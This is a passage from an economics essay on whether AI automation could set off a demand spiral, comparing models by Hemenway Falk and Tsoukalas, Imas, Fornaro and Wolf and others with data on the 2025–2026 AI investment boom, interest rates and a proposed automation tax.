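Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas introduce their model with the idea that each round of layoffs erodes the purchasing power that firms depend on, but their baseline model contains only one round. Firms keep producing the same quantity, and the price falls until customers can afford all of it, so the lost $35 comes out of profits. Workers who keep their jobs keep their full wage. Weak sales don't cause further layoffs, because the level of sales doesn't affect how many tasks are profitable to automate.

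The baseline therefore has no multiplier, and its feedback ratio is zero. It gives a reason to expect more direct job losses than owners would choose if they could act together, which is a different claim from Citrini's. Further job losses would occur only if firms responded to weak sales by producing less. If they did so without changing their prices, then with a labour share of 60 per cent, the $35 of sales lost with each displaced worker would eliminate 0.21 of a job elsewhere. If the people who lost those jobs also recovered 30 per cent of their wages, later rounds of job losses would bring the feedback ratio to about 0.27.

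### What the single sector and thrifty owners contribute

If owners spend part of their profits in the sector, which the baseline rules out, the sector recovers some of the lost sales. When they spend 20 per cent and integration is free, each displaced worker costs the sector $26.25 in sales instead of $35. The loss reaches zero when they spend half, the threshold given earlier.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless find that owners' spending can't close the gap between the competitive and cooperative rates when integration is costly. With very many firms, the competitive rate remains 70 per cent and the cooperative rate 35 per cent. On the last task a firm automates, integration costs use up the whole saving, so the owner has nothing extra to spend, but the displaced worker's spending is still lost.

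This result depends on the model having a single sector, which loses whatever firms pay for AI and its integration. In a whole economy, other people would receive that money. If they and the owners each spent 35 per cent of their gains on domestic output, that would be enough to replace the lost sales, whether AI cost $30 or $80.

The paper defends modelling a single sector by arguing that this understates the problem, because displaced workers also stop buying from other sectors. They do, and if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar across the whole economy, rather than 50 cents within the sector, the loss per displaced worker rises from $35 to $63. The people who receive the money would then have to spend 63 per cent of it to make up the loss. Moving from one sector to the whole economy increases both the lost spending and the spending that can replace it, and the model doesn't determine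 which increase is larger.

The outcome also depends on η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If they found better-paid work and η rose to 1.2, each displaced worker would add $10 to the sector's sales, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past had large, lasting losses of earnings. They accept that η tends to rise over time as people retrain and new occupations appear. They also argue that falling wages narrow the gap by making automation less attractive, but don't close it.

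Profits offer a way to test the theory. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so mass layoffs together with falling profits would be hard to explain without something like the trap. The paper predicts that this pattern will be strongest in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, and weaker among dominant technology companies. When the paper appeared in March 2026, its authors judged that displacement had not yet been large or fast enough to produce the pattern.

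### The proposed tax

The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's decision costs its rivals. The tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is $30 in the sector of seven firms and approaches $35 as the number of firms grows. Firms that pay it automate 35 per cent of tasks, the cooperative rate. The government could spend the revenue on retraining or wage insurance. If that raised the share of lost wages replaced from 30 to 60 per cent, the sector would lose $20 in sales per displaced worker instead of $35, and the tax could fall in proportion.

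To collect such a tax, the government would need to know how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest it could use payroll and procurement records. They also warn that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad. A tax on profits would not work in their model, because the automation rate that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax.

They reject universal basic income as a remedy for a similar reason. A basic income adds a fixed amount to sales and leaves the gain from automating each task unchanged. But they judge a policy by whether it reduces automation, and a policy that doesn't can still support demand. A basic income that replaced the lost spending would protect jobs at other firms even if the first round of layoffs were just as large. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, supports the automation tax but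 disagrees with the paper about basic income. He would exempt firms that share their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

The left-wing newsletter Unpopular Front considers the tax too timid. It compares the trap to Karl Marx's account of competition, in which rivalry forces firms into choices that damage the system they all depend on, and to Keynes's warning that wage cuts help an employer acting alone but reduce demand when every employer makes them. It argues that if competition does this much harm, society should coordinate investment itself.

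### Imas and the limits of what owners want

Imas also begins with an island, where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is cheap. When machines take over the coconut harvest as well, the workers have no wages and buy nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000. The owners have no reason to build more machines or run the existing ones at full capacity.

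In Imas's numerical example, described earlier, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 5 per cent cuts output from 100 to about 52. This result relies heavily on satiation, the assumption that people eventually have enough of everything on sale. Because of satiation, lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income by only 2, from 38 to 40. Imas also derives the threshold labour share below which output shrinks. The next table applies this threshold to his example with larger increases in that spending.

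| Spending that doesn't depend on income | Labour share below which output falls |
|---|---|
| 38 (no increase) | 60% |
| 40 (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Output doesn't fall at any labour share |

With strong satiation, even a small drop in the labour share reduces output, but if cheaper goods lead people to buy much more, the economy can lose most of its wage income and still grow. Imas's argument that a contraction would take a very large fall in the labour share holds only towards the bottom of the table. In his example, output starts to shrink once the share drops below 57 per cent.

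Owners' saving matters as much as satiation. With the labour share still at 5 per cent and the other spending at 40, output stays at 100 if owners spend 58 cents of each extra dollar, rather than the 20 cents Imas assumes. That spending could be investment as well as consumption.

There is some historical evidence against the strong version of satiation. Citrini puts the American labour share at 64 per cent in 1974 and 56 per cent in 2024. With Imas's MPCs and no change in other spending, that fall would have lowered output by about 14 per cent. The economy grew a great deal over those fifty years, so other sources of spending must have more than made up the difference. A defender of Citrini's scenario could reply that AI would lower the labour share more in four years than it fell in those fifty, and that new kinds of spending take time to develop.

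Imas himself thinks an actual contraction unlikely, partly because the change would be gradual, with people keeping an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust, or where regulations require human judgment. He also doubts that the rich would run out of things to buy. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning, international travel or video games, and AI could create new products, such as life extension services, that attract owners' spending and firms' investment. Finally, he expects political pressure to lead to more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public investment fund before output fell.

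Lower interest rates might also raise investment enough to use up owners' savings. Imas rules this out by assuming that rates have a floor, while Fornaro and Wolf find that monetary policy can turn an AI slump into a boom.

How far the labour share would fall is uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds new tasks for people to a model of AI adoption. In the model, the labour share drops while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 per cent if they fully balance automation. Both figures are far above Imas's 5 per cent. In his example, a labour share of 40 per cent would reduce output by 23 per cent if the other spending stayed at 40.

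### Loops that work through saving

Some economists have found that automation can undermine itself in a different way, by reducing saving. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save part of their wages and those savings pay for the economy's machines. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and workers save less. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent, then drops to 4.2 per cent below its starting level after the stock of machines has shrunk by 65 per cent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

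In the demand spiral, by contrast, income moves to people who save too much of it. This account therefore favours giving money to people who will spend it, while the other favours giving it to people who will invest it. Imas suggests that a public fund paying dividends to every citizen could do some of both.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe how job losses can slow automation for a time. While automation still depends on workers' savings, replacing workers too quickly removes part of its funding. At a point they call "breakaway", the owners of machines and AI save enough to fund further automation themselves, and lower wages no longer slow it in this way. Total pay can still remain substantial after breakaway if AI makes people much more productive at the tasks they still do.

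## The view that the savings are spent elsewhere and demand holds up

Economists who reject the spiral accept that displaced workers spend less. But they expect the savings from automation to reach other people through lower prices, higher profits or new investment, and they expect those people to spend the money. Sales would shift to different businesses, but total demand would hold up.

### Krugman and Citadel Securities

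Days after the Citrini scenario appeared in February 2026, Krugman replied in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that its macroeconomics was wrong. He accepts that AI could destroy some industries quickly, and that the workers and investors who lose out will spend less. But if AI also makes the economy much more productive, prices fall and real incomes rise in industries that AI doesn't displace, and the people there spend more. He gives the example of video rental shops, which were everywhere in 2005 and had nearly vanished a few years later. He can think of no case in which such disruption caused a general economic crisis, and he notes that the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

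Krugman allows one exception. If the firms or workers who lost out were deep in debt, they might have to cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence of this.

The exception is wider than he suggests. Debt is one reason people cut their spending sharply when they lose income, but a household with no savings has to do the same even if it owes nothing. In the feedback formula, a gap between the two groups' MPCs reduces demand whatever its cause. The video shops are also a weak precedent, because they employed so few people that even a high feedback ratio would not have shown up in national figures.

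Citadel Securities (2026) made a similar case in more detail, in a piece written by Frank Flight, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight treats automation as a rise in productivity, which lets firms produce more at lower cost. Either prices fall, which raises what people can buy, or profit margins grow, which gives firms more to invest. He concedes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but says they still spend some of it. And if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must also rise, because the national accounts define output as their sum.

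He also expects the price of computing to limit automation, which the Citrini scenario leaves out. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Firms would stop automating a task once the computing cost more than a person. Recent evidence is mixed. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the cost of AI chips per unit of computing has fallen steeply, but that memory is becoming a bottleneck.

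Flight's last argument concerns new products. In 1930 Keynes predicted that rising productivity would shorten the working week to fifteen hours by the early twenty-first century. Productivity did rise, but people mostly used the gains to consume more, including goods and services that nobody in 1930 had imagined.

### Say, Ricardo and the machinery question

This argument was familiar two centuries ago. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say illustrated it with printing in his *Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in 1803. One printer could do the work of 200 copyists, but cheap books attracted so many new readers that the trade eventually employed more people than before. Economists later called this argument compensation theory, because new demand compensates for the jobs lost to machines.

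David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, at first agreed, but he changed his mind in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In his example, an employer who normally has £13,000 a year to pay workers has half of them build a machine. The next year, £7,500 of his capital is in the machine and only £5,500 is left for wages. His profit is the same, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

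Ricardo thought that people would invest whatever they saved, so he wasn't worried about a lack of customers. But he also thought that money invested in a machine could no longer pay wages. His example shows that the demand for labour can fall even when all the money is spent. He expected cheaper goods to help owners save more, which would pay for new jobs in time.

### What an accounting identity can prove

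Flight is right that measured output can't boom for years while nobody buys anything. But his accounting identity implies only that if output rises, some kind of spending has risen too. We can't infer from it that output will rise, or that firms will sell everything they planned to.

National accounts even count unsold goods as spending. When the islanders made $2,500 of goods and planned to buy only $2,400, the unsold $100 went into inventories, which statisticians record as investment. Recorded spending therefore equalled output, even though firms were about to cut production.

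Output can also grow while employment falls. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 5 per cent and sales grow by 2 per cent. Output, income and spending are all 2 per cent higher, yet firms need about 3 per cent fewer workers. To keep everyone employed, demand has to grow as fast as productivity.

Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require five conditions at once: faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no response from government budgets, hardly any new investment, and no limit on computing power. A collapse on Citrini's scale might need all five, but a smaller shortfall would not. If the labour share fell from 60 to 55 per cent, with MPCs of 0.5 for workers and 0.05 for owners, other spending would have to rise by 2.25 per cent of GDP to offset the lower consumption, before accounting for taxes and imports. Any smaller rise would lead to some further job losses.

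Josh Bivens says in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a presentation for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, that higher productivity raises total income by definition, and that this income creates jobs in other industries *if* people spend it. If people don't, he wants the government and the central bank to raise spending.

### Prices have to fall as fast as pay

Price cuts can fully protect workers' purchasing power only if prices fall by at least the same percentage as total pay. That is difficult even when firms pass on all their savings, because wages are only part of a product's price.

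In an economy with $100 of output, split into $60 of wages and $40 of profit, automation that cuts the wage bill by 5 per cent saves firms $3. If competition forces them to pass on the whole saving, prices fall by 3 per cent. Workers' remaining $57 now buys what $58.76 bought before, so they have lost about 2 per cent of their purchasing power. Owners still receive $40, which buys about 3 per cent more. For prices to fall by 5 per cent, as the wage bill did, profits would have to shrink by 5 per cent as well.

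Price cuts still help a good deal. If customers are a cross-section of the population and firms pass on a share *p* of what they save, the first-round change in demand is

−(c_w − c_p) × (1 − p × s) × w

where *s* is the labour share and *w* is the lost wage, as before. With a labour share of 60 per cent, full price cuts remove 60 per cent of the fall in demand. Owners are customers too, and they save part of what they gain from lower prices. The table shows the feedback ratio for three pairs of MPCs, without taxes or imports.

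| Share of savings passed on in lower prices | MPCs 0.50 and 0.05 | MPCs 0.75 and 0.10 | MPCs 0.90 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| All | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Krugman's mechanism can therefore shrink the feedback by more than half, but it can't eliminate the feedback unless the people who gain from lower prices have as high an MPC as those who lost their pay. Lower prices also don't reduce a displaced worker's mortgage payments.

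### When losses in one sector reach the others

*Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2020) studies when a shock to one part of the economy reduces demand in the rest. The paper is about pandemic lockdowns, but its model is also relevant to Krugman's claim that disrupting one part of the economy need not lower total demand.

The model starts with an economy that makes a single product. Some people can't work for a while, so they produce and earn nothing. Since nobody's marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is above 1, their spending falls by no more than the output they have stopped making. Everyone still at work therefore has enough customers, even if the people who lost their income can't borrow.

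This reassuring result doesn't apply to automation. Guerrieri and colleagues mention in a footnote that it can fail when a shock raises some people's incomes and lowers others'. Automation does this because output continues while income moves from workers to owners and customers.

They then divide the economy into two sectors. Sector A, which includes restaurants and hotels, shuts completely for one period, and sector B stays open. People who can't eat out may buy more from B instead, or they may put off spending until the restaurants reopen. If they are readier to wait than to switch, B loses sales even when everyone shares the lost income equally. If A's workers bear the loss alone and some can't borrow, they buy less from B as well, so a shortage of demand becomes more likely. B has too few customers when

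MPC of A's workers > extra spending on B for each dollar no longer spent on A

The right-hand side describes people whose income hasn't changed. Suppose laid-off waiters cut 80 cents of spending for each dollar they lose, while other households move only 50 cents of each restaurant dollar to B. Then B's firms also have to cut jobs.

If people in the model are equally ready to wait and to switch, both responses are fairly strong, and the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, B's output falls by A's share of the economy times the share of people who can't borrow. If A is a fifth of the economy and half of all people can't borrow, B shrinks by 10 per cent. Out of 100 workers, 20 lose their jobs in A and B loses the equivalent of eight more, so the feedback ratio is 0.4.

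Unlike in a lockdown, A's products stay on sale under automation, so customers have no reason to postpone buying, which removes one cause of the demand shortage. But the displaced workers still buy less from B, and B's sales hold up only if the people who gained the money spend enough of it there to make up the difference. Guerrieri and colleagues also show that a shortage in B is always more likely when A buys some of its inputs from B. An insurer that replaces its clerks with software, for example, needs fewer desks and canteen meals.

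How much new spending raises demand depends on who receives it. In the model, it goes to people who still work in B, and none reaches the laid-off workers of A, who would spend the most of any extra dollar. An extra dollar of government purchases therefore raises output by only one dollar, with no further rounds of spending. Some businesses in B may also close for good because of weak sales, and demand falls again when their workers lose their incomes.

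### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

American demand was strong in late 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 5.8 per cent. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026) cites an estimate that both would slow to 2.9 per cent in the fourth quarter.

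AI investment was a large part of this growth. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent between 2009 and 2024. Software investment stayed on its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a lower figure of 1.4 per cent for the first quarter, up from 0.7 per cent. This figure includes data centre construction, networking equipment and only the part of computer spending that is above its old trend.

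The money comes largely from a few companies. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from roughly $97 billion five years earlier. He cites projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

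At least for now, these firms are not hoarding their profits, but much of what they buy comes from abroad. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, estimate that imports supply about 90 per cent of American high-technology equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the effect on growth, using figures from the Federal Reserve staff note by Soto and colleagues. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, these imports subtracted 0.45 points, and the net contribution was 0.73.

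Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, reached a similar conclusion in *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, November 2026). He found that imports of computers and chips largely offset the growth contributed by computer and software investment. The bank ING finds a bigger net effect. It estimates that this investment accounted for 44 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36 per cent after subtracting net imports. Both calculations include all software, so they count some investment that would have happened without AI.

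These figures help to estimate how much domestic demand the AI supplier's spending adds in the Citrini scenario, where a company cut its wage bill by $30 million and paid half of the savings to the supplier. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a data centre, and buildings and power the rest. If 90 per cent of the equipment is imported, about 40 cents of each dollar invested stays in the country. The supplier's $15 million of investment then adds $6 million of domestic demand, and with the same MPCs as before, first-round demand falls by $8.25 million.

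To close that gap, the supplier would have to invest almost $2.40 for every dollar it received. AI companies can do this during a boom by borrowing or selling shares, but not indefinitely. The money spent on imports becomes income in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico, and Fiori and colleagues expect these countries to buy more American exports as they grow, though perhaps slowly.

Some of the investment may also replace other investment. Home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres displaced it, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both explanations could be right if heavy borrowing for data centres helped to keep rates high.

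Profits are rising, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from automation. According to BEA, corporate profits grew by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, measured at annual rates. Bivens, using data up to 2025, found that profits' share of income at non-financial companies rose by about five percentage points between 2019 and 2023, then fell by two while more firms were adopting AI. By contrast, Lichtenberg quotes Bank of America analysts who said in February 2026 that recent productivity gains were going to profits while labour's share of GDP fell.

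There is little sign that savings from AI are reaching customers as lower prices. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that consumer prices in October were 3.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, or 3.3 per cent without food and energy. Fiori and colleagues found that even import prices for computers and chips, which had fallen for decades, have started to rise. These figures don't yet support Krugman's argument, in which falling prices are central. However, legal or accounting services could have become cheaper even as the overall index rose, and prices might have risen faster without AI.

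Strong demand in 2026 also doesn't show that payroll savings return as spending, because firms haven't saved much on payrolls yet. Soto and colleagues conclude that the data fit a period of building AI infrastructure rather than the start of widespread displacement. Technology companies are paying for this infrastructure with existing profits and borrowed money, which they hope to earn back later through automation.

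### If the boom ended while layoffs continued

AI investment is supporting demand before most of the expected layoffs, and it might fade just as they arrive.

If the investment that Klein measures fell from 2.5 per cent of GDP back to its old average of 1.3 per cent, and 40 per cent of the lost spending were domestic, first-round demand would fall by about 0.5 per cent of GDP. With a 25 per cent tax and 10 per cent imports, the multiplier is 1.16 for MPCs of 0.5 and 0.05, and 1.57 for MPCs of 0.9 and 0.2, so output would fall by 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. If everything were made at home, output would fall by 1.4 to 1.9 per cent. Imports would therefore limit the damage when the boom ended, as they limit its benefits.

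Chinn makes the same point in his November article, judging that the direct effect on GDP would be close to zero if investment and imports have similar multipliers. He expects more harm from falling share prices, which would reduce consumption, but doubts that this alone would make GDP shrink. Bivens is more worried. He puts the combined support from AI investment and share prices at nearly 1 per cent of GDP growth over the past year, at a generous estimate, and thinks that losing it quickly could come close to causing a recession. Telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000, and its collapse tipped the economy into a recession that Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, calls the mildest since the war.

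The end of the boom would also make each later layoff reduce demand by more. The company that cut $30 million from its wage bill reduced first-round demand by $8.25 million when its AI supplier invested what it received. If the supplier already had enough data centres and kept the money, the fall would be $14.25 million, over 70 per cent more. Lower interest rates might encourage home building and other investment to replace data centres, if the central bank was able and willing to cut them.

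Whether layoffs would continue depends on why the boom ended. If AI had disappointed its buyers, firms would have less reason to replace workers with it. If companies had built too many data centres, computing would become cheap and Flight's brake on automation would weaken. The second case is more dangerous for employment, because investment would fall while the incentive to automate grew.

Debt could make either case worse. Bivens found that technology companies were still paying for most of their investment from cash flow, and he saw few signs of the fragile financing that preceded the 2008 crisis. Van Nieuwerburgh, writing in September 2026, describes a shift towards leases, joint ventures and private loans, which make it harder to see who owes what. Krugman's exception was for losers with heavy debts, a group that could include some of the boom's biggest winners if AI investment collapsed.

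## The view that interest rates and government budgets decide the outcome

Some economists think that whether an advance in AI leads to a slump or a boom depends on how the central bank and the government respond. If owners save most of what they gain, the central bank can cut interest rates to help turn those savings into investment, and the government can use taxes and subsidies to move some of the money back to people who will spend it. If neither happens, firms sell less and employ fewer people. Fornaro and Wolf set out this view in a model that can produce both outcomes.

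### Workers, capitalists and tasks

Nine tenths of the people in the model are workers, who own nothing and spend all their pay each year. The rest are the wealth-loving capitalists described earlier, who own all the capital and earn no wages. Fornaro and Wolf set the model's parameters so that an extra dollar of wealth raises a capitalist's yearly consumption by about one cent.

Firms produce goods by combining many tasks. Some tasks require people. Machines can do the rest more cheaply than people, so firms automate all of those. An advance in AI raises *J*, the share of tasks that machines can do. Firms spend the same amount on every task, so *J* is also the capital share of income, and workers receive the remaining 1 − *J*.

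Wages are sticky, meaning they fall only slowly when people are out of work, so unemployment can last. The central bank controls the real interest rate, the interest rate minus inflation.

### A slump when the interest rate stays fixed

Fornaro and Wolf first suppose that the central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was before AI advanced. Workers spend their whole income, (1 − J)Y. The rest of demand is capitalists' consumption, *C*, and investment, *I*:

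Y = (1 − J)Y + C + I

Subtracting workers' income from both sides leaves

JY = C + I

The left side is the total income of capital. With a fixed interest rate, this income determines what the capital is worth, and therefore how wealthy capitalists are and how much they consume. It also determines how much firms invest, because they buy machines in line with what they expect the machines to earn. Both sides of the equation therefore depend only on *JY*, and only one positive value of *JY* makes them equal. If *J* rises, *Y* has to fall in proportion:

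Y_new / Y_old = J_old / J_new

In the paper's numerical example, this ratio is 0.40/0.43, which accounts for the 7 per cent fall in output mentioned earlier. Fornaro and Wolf don't report the figures in the next two paragraphs, which are original calculations from the paper's parameters. If output starts at 100, workers spend 60, capitalists consume 10.7 and firms invest 29.3. After automation, capitalists' consumption and investment are unchanged, but workers spend only 53, so output falls to 93.

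Workers' total income falls by 11.6 per cent and employment by 12.8 per cent. People who keep their jobs earn about 1.4 per cent more in real terms, so the unemployed bear the whole loss. Of every 100 jobs, the lower labour share removes 5, lower output removes 6.6, and higher real wages remove 1.2. The feedback ratio is therefore about 1.3, close to the ceiling of 1.5 for an economy where workers receive 60 per cent of income.

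This is a severe slump, but output eventually settles at a lower level because capitalists' consumption and investment don't fall.

In this model, investment doesn't rise even though machines can do more. Firms want machines for the newly automated tasks, but lower sales make them want fewer machines overall, and the two effects cancel exactly. As a result, the economy never gets most of the benefit of the new technology. Under the paper's parameters, it would need about 23 per cent more capital to reach the 10 per cent gain in potential output. With the old capital stock, even full employment would raise output by only 0.6 per cent.

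Fornaro and Wolf call the result a "paradox of productivity". A firm that automates a task can do it for about 23 per cent less, and it cuts its price by the same percentage. It sells about 21 per cent more, but its revenue falls by 7 per cent, as every other firm's does. Each firm would like the others to keep paying their workers, much like the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's trap.

### How much depends on workers spending everything

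The labour-share formula matches this 7 per cent only when workers spend everything. In the next table, the labour share still falls from 60 to 57 per cent, but the MPCs change.

| Workers' MPC | Owners' MPC | Fall in output | Fall in output with 25% tax and 10% imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
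| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Most of the 7 per cent fall in output comes from the model's assumption that workers save nothing. If they instead spend half of each extra dollar, output falls less than a third as much, and if they spend a quarter, it falls by under 1 per cent. The model also leaves out foreign trade and any tax or benefit that would cushion the fall.

The assumption of a high marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is more reasonable over a decade than over a year, because workers' savings eventually run out. Fornaro and Wolf compare the economy before AI with the state it settles into afterwards, so the assumption suits their question better than it would suit a forecast of next year's unemployment. But many workers own a house or have a pension invested in shares, so they would receive some of the gains.

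Fornaro and Wolf call their calibration "highly speculative". Their 10 per cent gain in potential output lies between Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 1 per cent over a decade and the much larger estimates of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

Treating a fixed real interest rate as the absence of policy is also a problem, because most central banks would cut rates long before an eighth of all jobs had disappeared. The slump is better understood as a measure of how much stimulus they would have to provide.

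### A boom when the central bank keeps everyone employed

If the central bank instead sets the interest rate that keeps everyone employed, which economists call the natural rate, firms can sell what their new machines produce. They therefore invest heavily, and output gradually rises to 10 per cent above its starting level. Workers' share of income falls, but income grows enough that, under the paper's parameters, their total pay ends up about 4.5 per cent higher than before AI, compared with 11.6 per cent lower in the slump.

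Pay can therefore rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, even estimate that this fall accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They assume a competitive economy, so their result applies mainly when demand is strong enough to keep people in work.

In the model, the real interest rate rises at first because firms need money for new machines. Once they have built most of them, weak consumption pulls the rate down, from 5.5 per cent before AI to about 4.7 per cent. A permanent difference of 0.8 percentage points in the interest rate therefore separates an economy producing 93 from one producing 110. Capitalists and firms in the model respond very strongly to a lasting change in interest rates. If real people and firms respond less, the central bank would need a much larger cut to get the same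 boom.

Workers also lose before they gain. In the first year of the example, their share of income drops from 60 to 58.5 per cent, while output barely grows because firms haven't yet installed the extra machines. Real wages must fall by about 2.2 per cent for firms to keep everyone on. Employers don't cut wages in money terms while everyone has a job, so prices rise by about 2.2 per cent instead. If the central bank allowed no inflation that year, about 4 per cent of jobs would disappear. These figures are again original calculations, but Fornaro and Wolf's simulation has the same early spike in inflation. After a few years, more machines make workers more productive and inflation drops slightly below target.

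### Whether AI raises or lowers prices

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation affects prices in two ways. Higher productivity pushes them down, but when machines take over tasks, full employment also requires lower real wages, which pushes prices up. Inflation is most likely when a technology replaces many workers but makes production only a little cheaper. Many people expect AI to lower inflation instead, including Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, who wrote in November 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" because it raises productivity.

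*Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) gives other reasons to expect early inflation. AI lowers inflation in the short run only if its efficiency gains outweigh the costs it adds for firms. Firms adopting AI have to reorganise work, clean up data and train staff, so their productivity can dip before it improves. They also compete for scarce chips and specialists. The BIS, a bank owned by central banks, likewise considers AI's effects on demand already large, but the size and timing of its effects on supply still uncertain.

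Central banks would therefore have to decide what to do before they knew which kind of change they faced. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Lenzu explains that rising output could mean that demand is too strong or that the economy can now produce more, and that the data may look the same in both cases for years. In the 1990s, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan resisted calls to raise interest rates because he believed computers had raised the economy's capacity. He was right about capacity, but share prices still rose too far and crashed.

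Lenzu worries about a harder version of Greenspan's problem, in which AI raises costs now while share prices depend on profits that are years away. Raising interest rates would restrain inflation but might bring down share prices, which would reduce spending. Lower rates would protect share prices but add to inflation. Bivens thinks rising share prices have so far supported American demand more than AI investment has, and that they are the more fragile support.

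### One interest rate for the whole economy

A central bank can raise total spending, but it can't choose which industries receive the money. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, model an economy in which one sector, accounting for 30 per cent of spending, adopts AI and the rest doesn't. In their model, wages can't fall at first, and workers can't move between sectors.

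In the model, two kinds of AI would raise the sector's output by the same amount if everyone stayed employed. One makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, and the other gives some of those tasks to machines. Before either is introduced, an interest rate of about 4.2 per cent keeps everyone employed. When AI makes workers more productive, the central bank has to cut the rate by 1.48 percentage points to restore full employment. When machines take over tasks, it has to cut the rate by 3.34 points, to 0.83 per cent. In that second case, an economy that started with a rate of 3 per cent would reach zero before everyone was back at work.

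Automation requires the larger cut because it takes tasks away from workers directly. Firms also compete for a fixed stock of machines, which raises their costs and prices and so reduces their sales. The size of the AI sector doesn't change the cut required, but the cut raises inflation. Households spend only 30 cents of each extra dollar in the sector that has lost jobs. The other 70 cents go to businesses that already employ everyone they can and therefore raise their prices. Once the rest of the economy is at full employment, each percentage point taken off the unemployment rate adds almost two points to inflation.

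These job losses have a different cause from those in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Brault and colleagues assume that all households are alike, so automation doesn't move income from spenders to savers. In their model, people lose their jobs because firms need fewer workers and wages don't fall. If workers also spent more of each dollar than owners do, demand would be weaker still, and the central bank would probably have to cut interest rates further.

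The result depends on how easily workers and machines can move between sectors. If workers can move at no cost, the necessary cut shrinks from 3.34 points to 1.05, which is why Brault and colleagues recommend retraining and help with changing jobs alongside lower interest rates. Letting machines move raises the cut to 4.09 points, because the AI sector draws machines from other firms and so raises those firms' costs. Both results come from a model in which the total stock of machines is fixed for a time. If firms could quickly build more machines, automation would raise costs less or even lower them.

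Brault and colleagues also object to cutting rates at all. Automation permanently reduces how many workers the AI sector needs, and low interest rates can keep people in jobs that will eventually disappear. This is a reason to combine lower rates with help for workers who need to change industries. It is a weaker reason to accept high unemployment, since workers can't change industries unless others are hiring.

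### The zero lower bound

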